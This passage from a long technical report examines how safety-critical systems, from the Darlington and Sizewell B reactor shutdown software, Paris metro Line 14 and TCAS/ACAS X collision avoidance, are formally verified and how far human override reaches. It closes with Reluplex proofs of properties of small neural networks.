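The comparison took about 35 person-years, although the software was small. The rod system had only about 2,500 lines of executable code, but each system's specifications, code and proofs filled 25 thick binders. Ontario Hydro hired Alan Wassyng as a consultant for six weeks, and he stayed for nearly ten months.

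Craigen and colleagues put the cost of the verification at a quarter of the C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers, while Kelly gives figures of $18 million and "upwards of" $30 million. The delay probably cost more than the verification itself. It lasted at least two or three months, and perhaps a year, and each month cost Ontario Hydro C$20 million in interest. The company had expected computers to save it about C$1 million.

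The board allowed full power in February 1990, but told Ontario Hydro that the software was "unsuitable in the longer term" and needed a redesign. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) explains that the first licence allowed no changes to the shutdown systems, because the regulator feared that any change would invalidate the verification and engineers would have to repeat all of it to know whether the software was still safe.

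To address that problem in the redesign, engineers listed the changes they expected to make and put each one in its own module, so that it would not affect the rest of the program. This is Parnas's principle of information hiding. They also proved properties for ranges of constants instead of single values. If a proof covers every trip limit between 100 and 120, for example, engineers can move the limit from 105 to 110 without a new proof. Such a proof covers a family of programs, but people have to define the family in advance.

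Verification now happened during development. Engineers checked the design against the requirements and then the code against the design, which split one very large comparison into two smaller ones. Lawford and Wassyng describe tools that turned the tables into theorems for PVS, a program that helps people construct and check proofs. The regulator could then pick a slice of the finished software to examine closely, and the developers could not predict which slice it would be. Wassyng and colleagues regard this as a good model for certification if the regulator already trusts the people and the process.

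### Sizewell B and its simpler second system

Sizewell B in Suffolk relied on much more software. Shape of Code's *Street cred has no place in guidelines for nuclear power stations* (2013) reproduces figures from the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Verification and Validation of Software Related to Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation* (1999). The protection functions took around 100,000 lines of source code, not counting comments and some supporting software. Each of the four channels also had around 100,000 lines of configuration and calibration data. An error in that data could make a correct program trip the reactor at the wrong level.

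Specialists from the British Computer Society objected to the program's size in an open letter to the nuclear inspectorate, which The Independent reported. They called it unsatisfactory to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines. They suggested upgrading the reactor's other protection system, which used directly wired switches and no computers.

That secondary system had been part of the plan for years. In Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, a minister explained that the computerised primary system would protect against all faults, and the non-computerised secondary system against the "less unlikely" ones. A software error alone would therefore not leave the reactor unprotected in the more probable accidents, but protection against the rarest ones depended on the software.

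Before the reactor started, the station's owner, Nuclear Electric, had the primary system's code checked with MALPAS, a static analysis tool. MALPAS checks code against a statement of its intended function, as Airbus's later unit proof does, so it goes further than Astrée's search for run-time errors. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, also cites Nuclear Electric's work on showing that the contents of the memory chips were equivalent to the source code. This work addresses the compiler problem Kelly raised at Darlington.

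Britain still uses both precautions. *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (Nuclear Engineering International, 2020) reports that the engineering firm Atkins won the contract in 2020 to analyse Hinkley Point C's protection software with the same tool. When the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assessed that reactor type, the designers had to show that an added backup system was sufficiently different from the computer-based ones. Proof and a separate simple system protect against different mistakes. The separate system can still act if the main system's specification is wrong, unless both rest on the same wrong assumption.

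### Override in one direction

Operators can trip a reactor at any time by pressing a button, but stopping the protection system is much harder. These systems are usually designed so that a protective action, once begun, runs to completion, and only a deliberate reset can then return the equipment to normal. Even an operator who thinks the alarm is false has to let the rods fall and investigate afterwards.

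The rule makes sense because an unnecessary trip loses some electricity, while preventing a necessary one could destroy the reactor. The rule also removes the need for a quick decision. Boeing expected pilots to respond to a runaway stabilizer in about four seconds, whereas reactor designers commonly aim for a plant that needs no human action in about the first 30 minutes of an accident. In *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, ONR likewise asks designers to minimise the need for people to intervene at short notice.

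On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania tripped automatically within seconds of losing its normal supply of cooling water to the steam generators. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape. Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident, but the operators soon cut their flow sharply because an instrument showed a high water level in one vessel and they believed the whole system was too full. They took more than two hours to block the open valve, and about half the core melted.

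The trip had worked, but emergency cooling has to continue for hours. Operators sometimes have good reasons to adjust it during that time, so designers cannot simply forbid intervention. As on Air France 447, the crew had working controls and plenty of time but misunderstood what was happening.

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could briefly power the reactor's pumps. They had blocked an automatic trip that would have shut the reactor down when the test began, because they wanted to be able to repeat the test. They had also withdrawn most of the control rods, which left the reactor very unstable.

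When an operator finally pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods briefly strengthened the reaction in the lower part of the core, because graphite sections at their lower ends displaced water that had been absorbing neutrons. The rods also took nearly 20 seconds to insert fully. The power surged within seconds and the reactor exploded. The blocked trip might not have prevented this, since it would have used the same rods. A shutdown button is a reliable human override only if pressing it is safe in every state the reactor can reach.

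### Triton: rewriting the protection system

In 2017 attackers broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its emergency shutdown controllers, which do much the same job as a reactor's protection system. The attackers used malware, now called Triton, to try to load their own code into the controllers. Some controllers detected an inconsistency and shut down the plant, and the resulting investigation uncovered the attack.

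Before the attack, the controllers had a bounded job only because nobody had changed their program. They had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. The redundant processors gave no protection against an altered program loaded into all of them, and any earlier formal proof would have applied only to the code the attackers were replacing.

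A protection system therefore needs a barrier against changes, such as Apollo's woven memory, as well as limits on what it can do. For the reactor type planned for Hinkley Point C, ONR asked the designers to ensure that network messages could only travel out of the protection system, and to justify the few wired connections into it. Operators and other computers can then see what the system is doing but cannot send it commands over the network.

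### A verified demonstrator

Better tools have made proof more practical since Darlington. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paid the software company Galois to build a demonstration reactor trip system, HARDENS, and lists the final report under January 2023. The system has sensors, actuators that stand in for shutdown equipment, and reprogrammable chips. Galois' *Demonstrating Rigorous Digital Engineering for Nuclear Power Plant Systems* describes a three-core processor that is "formally assured", whereas Darlington's engineers had proved nothing about their hardware.

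A later NRC document draws on HARDENS to propose building protection systems "correct by construction", which means producing the mathematical evidence as the design develops. One reason it gives for expecting this to work is that the protection logic is simple. Bounded scope and formal verification support each other here, because a system with a small job is easier to specify and prove correct.

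HARDENS is a demonstrator and does not protect a real reactor. It also leaves out part of the Triton problem. Galois emphasises how disastrous it would be for an adversary to gain control of a nuclear plant's systems, but Kiniry notes in *High Assurance Rigorous Digital Engineering for Nuclear Safety (HARDENS)* that the project did not yet include security engineering.

### Regulators on AI

AI already adjusts some cooling systems and chemical plants within fixed limits, but nuclear regulators are proceeding slowly. ONR (2024) set out what it called a pro-innovation approach, following five British government principles that include safety, explainability and accountability. ONR also commissioned research into how it should regulate AI in safety and security functions. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* reports that the regulator has developed joint principles for regulating AI with its Canadian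 and American counterparts.

Practical trials have kept AI away from the trip decision. ONR (2026) reported on a seven-month project in which regulators and companies examined the use of AI for computer vision and data classification. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international exercise on AI that monitors nuclear plants in real time. An AI that only monitors cannot move a control rod, but its advice may still mislead operators who rely on it.

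ONR's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) refers to the "low level of maturity" of AI technologies. The phrase understates what AI can do by 2026, but it more fairly describes how well engineers can justify using AI in a reactor. The Darlington board rejected a few thousand lines of tested code because it could not review them, and a large neural network is much harder to review.

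AI could also influence a protection system without running inside it. ONR's draft principles cover the use of AI to write parts of a safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe. Under these principles, the plant's owner should check that such material is suitable and tell readers where AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis. If an AI overlooked a hazard and the reviewers missed it too, engineers could build and verify a shutdown system that doesn't measure the quantity needed to detect that hazard.

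## The driverless Paris metro line proved by the B method

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in October 1998 without drivers. Nobody on board can take over from the computers, so human override consists of the control centre's power to stop traffic. RATP, the metro's public operator, required its supplier to write the safety-critical software with the B method. Engineers using this method prove each step from specification to program as they go, whereas at Darlington the proof came after the code was written.

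### Why RATP asked for proof

In the 1980s RATP wanted to run trains closer together on line A of the RER, the regional express network, than traditional signals allowed, so it introduced SACEM. Chartier (2007), in *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems*, describes SACEM as the first safety-critical computing system in railways. According to *25 years of formal methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016), it had already passed its validation tests when trials on the track revealed unsafe behaviour. A group of experts that included Jean-Raymond Abrial, the inventor of the B method, then modelled the finished program mathematically. Bonvoisin's slides (2017) report that this work exposed about 20 unsafe scenarios in more than 60,000 lines of code, and that the developers corrected them before the system entered service in 1989.

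RATP responded by funding Atelier B, a set of software tools for the B method, and requiring Matra Transport International, now part of Siemens, to use it for Line 14's automatic train protection. This system calculates how far and how fast each train may go, and applies the emergency brake if the train exceeds those limits. A different function drives the train and chooses where it stops at the platform. Because the protection system can override that function, RATP did not class the choice of stopping point as safety-critical. As in a nuclear reactor, separating control from protection reduced the amount of software that engineers had to prove.

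### From model to code

The B method has five steps:

1. Engineers restate the written requirements as an abstract model. It has variables, operations that change them, and an invariant, which is a condition that must be true at the start and after every operation.
2. They refine the model, replacing abstract data and operations with more concrete ones, usually over several stages.
3. At each stage Atelier B generates proof obligations, the logical statements that must be true for the stage to be correct.
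4. An automatic prover handles most of the obligations, and engineers guide it through the rest.
5. Engineers or a translation tool turn the last and most concrete model into code.

A toy example shows how this works. Two trains run in the same direction along a track divided into numbered sections, and they may never occupy the same section. Let a be the section of the train in front and b the section of the train behind. The invariant is

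b < a

The abstract model lets the rear train advance by one section only if b + 1 < a, so its new section number, b + 1, is still less than a. The front train can always advance, because if b < a then b < a + 1.

Now suppose that the program stores g, the number of empty sections between the trains, and uses it to decide whether the rear train may move:

```
IF g > 0 THEN
    b := b + 1
    g := g - 1
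END
```

The engineers must state how the new variable relates to the old ones. Here the relation is g = a − b − 1, which *Foundations of the B Method* calls a gluing invariant. One proof obligation is that the program moves the rear train only when the abstract model allows it:

if g = a − b − 1 and g > 0, then b + 1 < a

Substituting a − b − 1 for g in the second condition gives a − b − 1 > 0. Adding b + 1 to both sides gives a > b + 1, as required. A second obligation is that the count stays correct after the move, and it does, because g − 1 = a − (b + 1) − 1.

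If the programmer had written g ≥ 0 by mistake, the same steps would give only a ≥ b + 1, which allows a = b + 1, so the proof fails. With the front train in section 6 and the rear train in section 5, g is zero and the faulty program would send the rear train into section 6. Astrée, the analyser Airbus uses, would not flag the faulty line, because it causes no run-time error.

### The size of the proof and the record since

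For Line 14, Chartier counts 115,000 lines of B, 86,000 lines of Ada code and 27,800 proof obligations, all of which the engineers proved. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) also gives 86,000 lines of Ada, but Bonvoisin's slides give 150,000. Proof replaced unit and integration tests, though the developers still tested the functions of the whole program.

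Provers complete most of the proofs in such projects without human help. In a typical train protection program that Lecomte and colleagues describe, the prover handled 83 per cent of 23,000 proof obligations by itself. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a system safety mailing list, describes another project in which only 3.3 per cent of 43,610 obligations needed human guidance. Those roughly 1,440 proofs took 4.6 person-months. For New York's Canarsie line, the post lists 28 person-months for formalising the requirements, slightly more than the combined total for refinement, guided proof and functional testing, which took 9 each.

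The proofs also rest partly on human judgement. In the typical program, engineers added 3,000 mathematical rules to help the prover, and people had to prove 15 per cent of them by hand. A wrong rule could let the prover accept a false statement, so a third party checks the handwritten proofs.

According to Lecomte and colleagues, nobody found a bug in Line 14's software after the proof was complete, either in testing or in operation. Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that the software had never needed modification. RATP had extended the line in 2003 and 2007, so the description of the track presumably changed while the program did not. According to Siemens Mobility's *Renewal and extension of Line 14 in Paris*, a new automation system started on 26 February 2024, and Railway PRO reports that it replaced the original. The proved program therefore ran for about 25 years, but the proof does not apply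 to its successor.

This record comes from the operator and from the company that maintains Atelier B, and it has no control group. ter Beek (2024), in *Formal Methods and Tools Applied in the Railway Domain*, describes a review of 328 studies and concludes that the field's empirical maturity is still limited, because many papers offer only examples or reports of experience. Better evidence comes from programs, such as SACEM, that engineers first tested and then proved. Since 2010 RATP has also applied proof to its suppliers' finished software, on lines 5 and 13 among others, and Bonvoisin reports that every time it found unsafe bugs that the suppliers' validation had missed. These results also come from RATP, but they compare two methods on the same code.

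B is widely used in railways. Alstom's Urbalis 400 train control system equips more than 100 metro lines, and Leuschel (2024) confirms in *Programming in B* that Alstom uses B to generate its code. A European project cited in *Software is infrastructure* projected that formal methods would save about five times what they cost. Few companies outside railways have followed. In Lecomte and colleagues' experience, industry adopts formal methods only when a standard or a customer demands them, or when they make a task about ten times faster.

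### What the proof took for granted

In the toy example, a and b are the positions stored in the computer. If the front train is really in section 6 but a sensor error puts it in section 7, the program can send the rear train into section 6 without violating the invariant. Chartier's list of safety properties for Line 14 includes the requirement that the computed positions match the trains' actual positions. No proof about software alone can establish that, because it also depends on the sensors.

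The toy example also ignores braking. A real train needs a distance of v²/2d to stop, where v is its speed and d its deceleration. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, that is 200 metres. If the brakes deliver only 0.8, the train needs 250 metres, and a program proved correct for 200 would brake 50 metres too late. The B method also excludes timing and the low-level software that runs the processor, because it covers only code that runs in sequence without interruptions.

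Proof also doesn't cover the first step, translating written requirements into an abstract model, which people must check by reading. Formalising the requirements helps by exposing ambiguities. Bonvoisin considered safety-critical software almost mastered by 2016, but said this was "by far, not the case for the system level".

Engineers have since tried to prove more of the system. For New York's Flushing line, the company CLEARSY used a related method, Event-B, to prove that trains could not collide, derail over an unlocked switch or exceed the speed limit. CLEARSY's *System Level Formal Verification* explains that the proof starts from assumed properties of the relays, the on-board computer and the train's mechanical behaviour, collected in a "book of assumptions". According to Atelier B (2013), experts from the supplier, Thales, and from New York City Transit checked these assumptions.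 The result holds only if the assumptions are true, but engineers can see which ones matter and test them.

#### Correct software with the wrong map

Train control software also relies on data about the track, such as the positions of signals and switches. For the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico, Siemens proved the software with B but had to check its assumptions about the track layout separately. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* reports that Atelier B ran out of memory on about 80 of these assumptions. Checking 100,000 items of data against 1,000 rules by hand used to take more than six months. Lecomte and colleagues say that suitable tools now do it in minutes, once engineers have written the rules in mathematical form.

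Main-line railways face the same problem on a larger scale. In 2019 a French high-speed train took a turnout at 165 km/h where the limit was 100. In response, France's land transport accident bureau recommended formal proof, among other tools, for checking the data used by ETCS, the European train control system. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes using the AI model Claude to draft rules that the data must satisfy. Engineers review the rules, and a solver checks the track data against each one. Claude has drafted 82 rules so far, 22 of them directly from the European specifications. If Claude misread a clause, the solver would check the data against the wrong rule, so human review matters most where the AI has interpreted a requirement.

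### A processor that checks its own arithmetic

A correct program can still give a wrong result if the hardware executes it incorrectly. Line 14 guards against this with a coded processor, a technique that RATP first used in SACEM. Every variable has two parts, a value and a control part that the processor updates alongside it. RailwaySignalling.eu's *Safety Critical Software in Railway Signalling* describes the approach as probabilistic, because a random error could in principle leave the two parts consistent.

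A simplified code shows the idea. Give each variable a fixed number called a signature. Its control part is the remainder when its value is divided by 97, plus the signature, and whenever a control part reaches 97 it starts again from zero. Suppose the program adds x and y:

| Variable | Value | Remainder | Signature | Control part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 200 | 6 | 31 | 37 |
| y | 150 | 53 | 17 | 70 |
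| x + y | 350 | 59 | 48 | 10 |

The processor adds 37 and 70 to get the last control part, which is 107, or 10 after subtracting 97. Subtracting the remainder, 59, gives −49, or 48 after adding 97. This is the sum of the two signatures, and it is the same whatever the values of x and y. Engineers can therefore calculate the correct signature before the train runs and store it in a separate checking device.

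If the processor subtracts instead of adding, the signature comes out as 14. If a memory fault changes the value from 350 to 351, the signature comes out as 47. The real code also includes a date, so the checking device can detect an outdated value. It uses far larger numbers, because with numbers this small a random error would go undetected about once in 97 times. Chartier gives a theoretical rate of one undetected error in 10¹² hours for the coded processor alone, and one in 10⁹ hours when the radio or track link between train and trackside is included.

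When the signature is wrong, the hardware puts the system into a safe state. Dollé notes in *Vital Software* that this also covers errors introduced by the compiler, which Kelly had criticised the Darlington proofs for not covering. However, the processor can still calculate correctly from false sensor data, as the Airbus computers did on Qantas flight 72.

### Stopping as a safe state

The coded processor only has to detect an error, because the train can then stop. Chartier describes the main safety measure in railway signalling as stopping all trains and switching off the traction power. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* traces this approach to the late nineteenth century, when engineers designed signals to show "stop" if a wire broke or a relay failed.

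The same source extends the idea to flight control, where it applies only to individual parts. An A320 can safely shut down a faulty computer because another takes over, but the aircraft itself has no safe stopped state until it is on the ground. Hitt and Mulcare (2001) therefore expect a fault-tolerant avionics system to recover from an error and isolate the fault as well as detect it. That requires spare computers and a way to decide which to trust, and the switch between them can also go wrong, as it may have on JetBlue flight 1230.

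Line 14 also has a closed track. Trains can move only along the rails, and screen doors separate the platforms from the track. This makes the protection software's task much simpler, since it mostly has to determine where each train is, how far it may go and whether it can stop in time. An airliner, by contrast, moves in three dimensions through weather and traffic that its makers do not control.

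Staff in the control centre can halt the whole line without first diagnosing a fault, so they don't need a pilot's manual skill or reaction speed to use this override. Air traffic controllers can keep aircraft on the ground, but they can only redirect those already flying.

Stopping a train mainly protects against collision and derailment. Chartier's list of accidents to guard against also includes fire, panic and electrocution. Passengers on a burning train may be in more danger if it stops in a tunnel than if it continues to the next station. For these cases the line depends on cameras, intercoms, evacuation plans and control-centre staff, who decide whether a train should stop where it is.

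## Airborne collision avoidance

Trains on Line 14 avoid collisions by stopping, which aircraft in flight cannot do. Air traffic control normally keeps aircraft apart. If it fails, airliners rely as a last resort on the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which advises one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS has a narrow scope and, in its original form, does not control the aircraft; the pilots carry out its advice. In 2002, one crew over southern Germany did the opposite of what TCAS advised, and the resulting collision killed 71 people. TCAS's successor, ACAS X, replaces hand-written rules with a computed table. Researchers have compressed one version of that table into small neural networks and proved some of the networks' properties.

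### How TCAS works

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the same devices that answer air traffic control's radar. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and the reply normally contains the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS then estimates the time left before the two aircraft are closest:

time left = distance / closing speed

TCAS bases its warnings on time to collision instead of distance, so a fast aircraft triggers a warning from further away than a slow one. When TCAS issued its main warning in the 2002 collision, the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots, which left 36 seconds.

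EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation, and the FAA's own booklet describe what follows:

1. Between 20 and 48 seconds before the closest point, a voice announces "traffic, traffic". The crew look for the other aircraft but do not manoeuvre yet.
2. Between 15 and 35 seconds before the closest point, one aircraft's TCAS usually classes the other as a threat first. It selects up or down and transmits its choice.
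3. The other aircraft's TCAS selects the opposite direction. If both have selected the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.
4. Each crew hears "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". The pilot disconnects the autopilot and starts the manoeuvre within five seconds, aiming for 1,500 feet per minute.
5. TCAS recalculates every second. It can ask for 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the direction, and it announces "clear of conflict" when the danger has passed.

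TCAS has a narrow scope. It never advises a turn, and it receives no information about what air traffic control has told either crew. Below about 1,000 feet it gives no advice to climb or descend, and stall and ground-proximity warnings take precedence over it. It also cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and a business jet collided over Brazil because the jet's transponder had stopped operating without its crew noticing, and all 154 people on the Boeing died. Safety studies cited by the FAA predicted that TCAS would cut near-collisions to less than a tenth of their previous number, though it would also cause a few new ones.

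### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots approached each other at right angles, both at 36,000 feet. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute before the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

A single air traffic controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft while also working at a second desk, on a different frequency, to handle a delayed Airbus. His colleague was resting, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Technical work had removed the visual conflict warning from the working controller's screen and disabled the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

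| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Air traffic control begins an instruction to descend quickly | |
| 36 | Crew begin to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; crew comply |
| 29 | Air traffic control repeats the instruction; crew acknowledge | Descending |
| 22 | Descending | TCAS: "increase descent" |
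| 13 | Descending | Crew report a "TCAS descent", which Zurich does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | Descending |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

A co-pilot with no official role on the Tupolev's flight pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the air traffic controller. The co-pilot objected again eight seconds before the collision.

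Both aircraft descended at similar rates and stayed within about 100 feet of each other's altitude. TCAS could reverse its advice only if the aircraft were already separated by more than 100 feet in the new direction. The engineers had added this condition to stop the advice from switching back and forth. Version 7.1 later added a reversal for aircraft that climb or descend together in this way.

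Either source of instructions would probably have prevented the collision on its own. If the Boeing had carried no TCAS and stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. The collision happened because the two safety systems gave contradictory instructions and there was no clear rule about which took priority.

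The written guidance was contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited any manoeuvre against TCAS advice but also described air traffic control as the main protection against collision. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller had priority. The BFU counted these contradictions among the causes, along with the late instruction from Zurich and the crew's decision to keep descending.

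### The rule that followed

In October 2002 BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow TCAS whatever air traffic control says. MiGFlug's company blog post *Überlingen* dates the resulting change to November 2003. Under the present rule, as EUROCONTROL describes it, pilots follow TCAS advice even when it contradicts a controller's instruction. Once they report the advice, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. Pilots may decline the advice if following it would endanger the aircraft, for instance by causing a stall, but they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

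Some autopilots now fly the manoeuvre themselves. Airbus has fitted this function to all A350s and A380s, to A330s built since April 2012 and to A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. In September 2021 it was active on about a third of the A330s and A320-family aircraft in operation. The crew can leave the autopilot engaged and monitor it, or fly the manoeuvre by hand. TCAS advice is startling, and so rare that pilots get little real practice in responding to it, which is the difficulty Bainbridge described. Automating the response avoids that problem as long as the advice is right.

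Überlingen is strong evidence against treating human override as a safety condition in itself. The Tupolev's commander had full power to disregard TCAS and used it in good faith, on the instruction of a qualified air traffic controller. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, and the Tupolev's crew did not know that the Boeing was descending. The two TCAS computers, however, had exchanged their choices of direction. BFU accepts that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but adds that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

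Overriding a coordinated system also affects people in other aircraft. The Boeing's crew responded correctly and died because the advice they followed assumed that the other aircraft would climb. EUROCONTROL warns that a wrong response can create a greater risk than carrying no TCAS.

TCAS relies on reported altitudes, so a faulty altimeter could produce bad advice, and a pilot who can see the other aircraft might then do better by ignoring it. EUROCONTROL responds that a pilot has little chance of telling, in the seconds available, whether the aircraft in view is the one that triggered the warning. Given the evidence from Überlingen, following the advice seems safer. As with a reactor trip, people can override the advice only within narrow limits.

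### Advice from a computed table

Engineers wrote and revised the rules in TCAS by hand over several versions. In ACAS X, which has been in development since 2009, a computer works out the advice beforehand and stores it in a large table. The developers supply a statistical model of how aircraft move and assign a penalty to each bad outcome, very high for a collision and lower for an unnecessary alert or a change of direction.

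Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 5. In one situation, the chance of collision is 2 per cent if the system does nothing and 0.1 per cent if it advises a climb. The expected penalty is 20 for doing nothing and 1 + 5 = 6 for the climb, so the table stores "climb". If the chance of collision when doing nothing were only 0.3 per cent, the expected penalty would be 3 and the table would store no alert. The real calculation, called dynamic programming, works backwards from the moment of closest approach, so each entry takes into account the best choices later on.

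In flight, ACAS X estimates the position and motion of both aircraft about once a second, allows for sensor errors, and looks up the best action. A European Union (2025) regulation accepts ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, as an alternative to TCAS. In April 2025, EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe.

The table does not change in flight, so ACAS X is as fixed as TCAS. But it is much harder to review, because an engineer can read a TCAS rule and object to it, while nobody can judge the table's millions of numbers by reading them.

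### Proving which advice is safe

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues worked out mathematically when a given piece of advice is safe, proved the result with a theorem prover, and compared it with the system's table of advice. They counted advice as safe if the aircraft never came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time.

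A simplified calculation shows what such a safe region looks like. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and TCAS advises one to climb. The pilot reacts after d seconds and accelerates upwards at a until the climb rate reaches v. Once the aircraft is climbing steadily, the height gained t seconds after the advice is

h(t) = v(t − d) − v²/2a

With EUROCONTROL's standard response of d = 5 seconds and a = 8 feet per second squared (a quarter of gravity), and with v = 25 feet per second, the climb reaches 100 feet after about 10.6 seconds. The advice is therefore safe if the aircraft will take at least that long to come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. If the pilot was descending at 1,500 feet per minute when the advice came, reaching the same height takes about 20 seconds.

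The proof similarly assumes that both aircraft keep a constant horizontal course and speed, that the other aircraft does not change its vertical speed, and that the pilot responds within a specified delay and with at least a specified strength. At Überlingen, the Tupolev broke the assumption about vertical speed by descending.

When Jeannin and colleagues compared their theorem with the version of ACAS X then in development, they found situations in which the table's advice lay outside the safe region. ACAS X can change its advice after a second, so such a conflict does not mean that a collision would follow. The researchers later extended the theorem to cover follow-up advice. The comparison still gave the developers specific table entries to investigate, which random simulation might never have reached.

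### Forty-five small networks

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also advise turns. Its original table took up two gigabytes, a lot for onboard computers. Researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table, eventually using 45 that together needed less than three megabytes. Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system selects the option with the lowest score.

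Testers had checked the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. These tests could not rule out a bad answer between the tested points, so Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove properties of the prototype networks for every input in a range.

#### Splitting into cases

Each network has 300 nodes of a type called ReLU. A node adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. A tiny network with one input x and two nodes could calculate

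y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose a solver has to prove that y never exceeds 3 when x lies between −2 and 3. It looks for a counterexample, an x in that range that makes y greater than 3. If x is positive, only the first node is active and y = x, which is at most 3. If x is negative, only the second is active and y = −x, which is at most 2. If x is zero, y is also zero. No case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for every x in the range.

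Within each case the equations are linear, and the standard simplex method solves them quickly. But there can be too many cases to solve one by one. With 300 nodes, each on or off, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

Reluplex delays splitting a node into its two cases. It allows the node's input and output to disagree temporarily, repairs disagreements as it searches, and splits a node only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to resolve the rest.

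#### What the solver found

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, the network advises "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| If it is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set level | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
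| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Time ran out |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The two properties about an aircraft directly ahead, the first of which is in the table, took an average of 11 minutes per network to prove. Katz and colleagues also tried other solvers on simpler questions, but these mostly failed to finish within four hours.

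Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft was distant and slow, but 35 networks violated this property. They later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice. A failed proof can therefore mean either that the network is wrong or that the people who wrote the property misunderstood what they wanted.

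These proofs concern the advice and do not establish whether following it prevents a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with that of Jeannin and colleagues to close this gap. The solver also used floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can in principle hide a counterexample. Jia and Rinard later showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this is a practical weakness in several verifiers.

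### Larger networks, narrower questions

Verification has become much faster since 2017. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, still used the ACAS Xu networks as a benchmark in 2025. The benchmark consists of 186 verification problems with a time limit of about two minutes each, and the leading tools solve them all. The competition has also used VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network.

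As the networks grow, however, the properties researchers try to prove usually become narrower. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of encounters. For an image classifier, researchers usually check whether small changes to one particular picture can change the label. A proof about one photograph of a stop sign therefore gives no assurance about a different photograph.

Networks that process images are hard to verify partly because of their size and partly because the properties to check are hard to specify. Engineers can define "directly ahead" exactly as a range of distances and angles, but they have no equivalent definition of "a child is about to step into the road" in pixel values, and a faster solver doesn't supply one. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for verifying convolutional networks, which are commonly used on images, still cites the ACAS Xu work as a sign that the technique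 "holds potential for verifying real-world DNNs" (deep neural networks).

### After retraining

Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network that failed the "weak left" property. Retraining changes the weights on which every proof about the old network depended. The retrained network might satisfy that property but violate one that the old network satisfied, so engineers have to check all the properties again.

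In the two-node example, if retraining changes the weight on the first node from 1 to 1.1, then y = 1.1x for positive x, and y reaches 3.3 when x is 3. This small change makes the property false, even though the proof was correct for the original weights.

A proof that leaves a margin can still hold after some changes. If the required limit had been 4 instead of 3, the original network would have stayed at least 1 below it. Showing that retraining moved y by no more than 0.3 anywhere in the range would then be enough to keep the result without a new search. The Darlington redesign used the same idea for trip limits, but a designer can list the limits a plant might need, whereas retraining may change every weight in a network at once.

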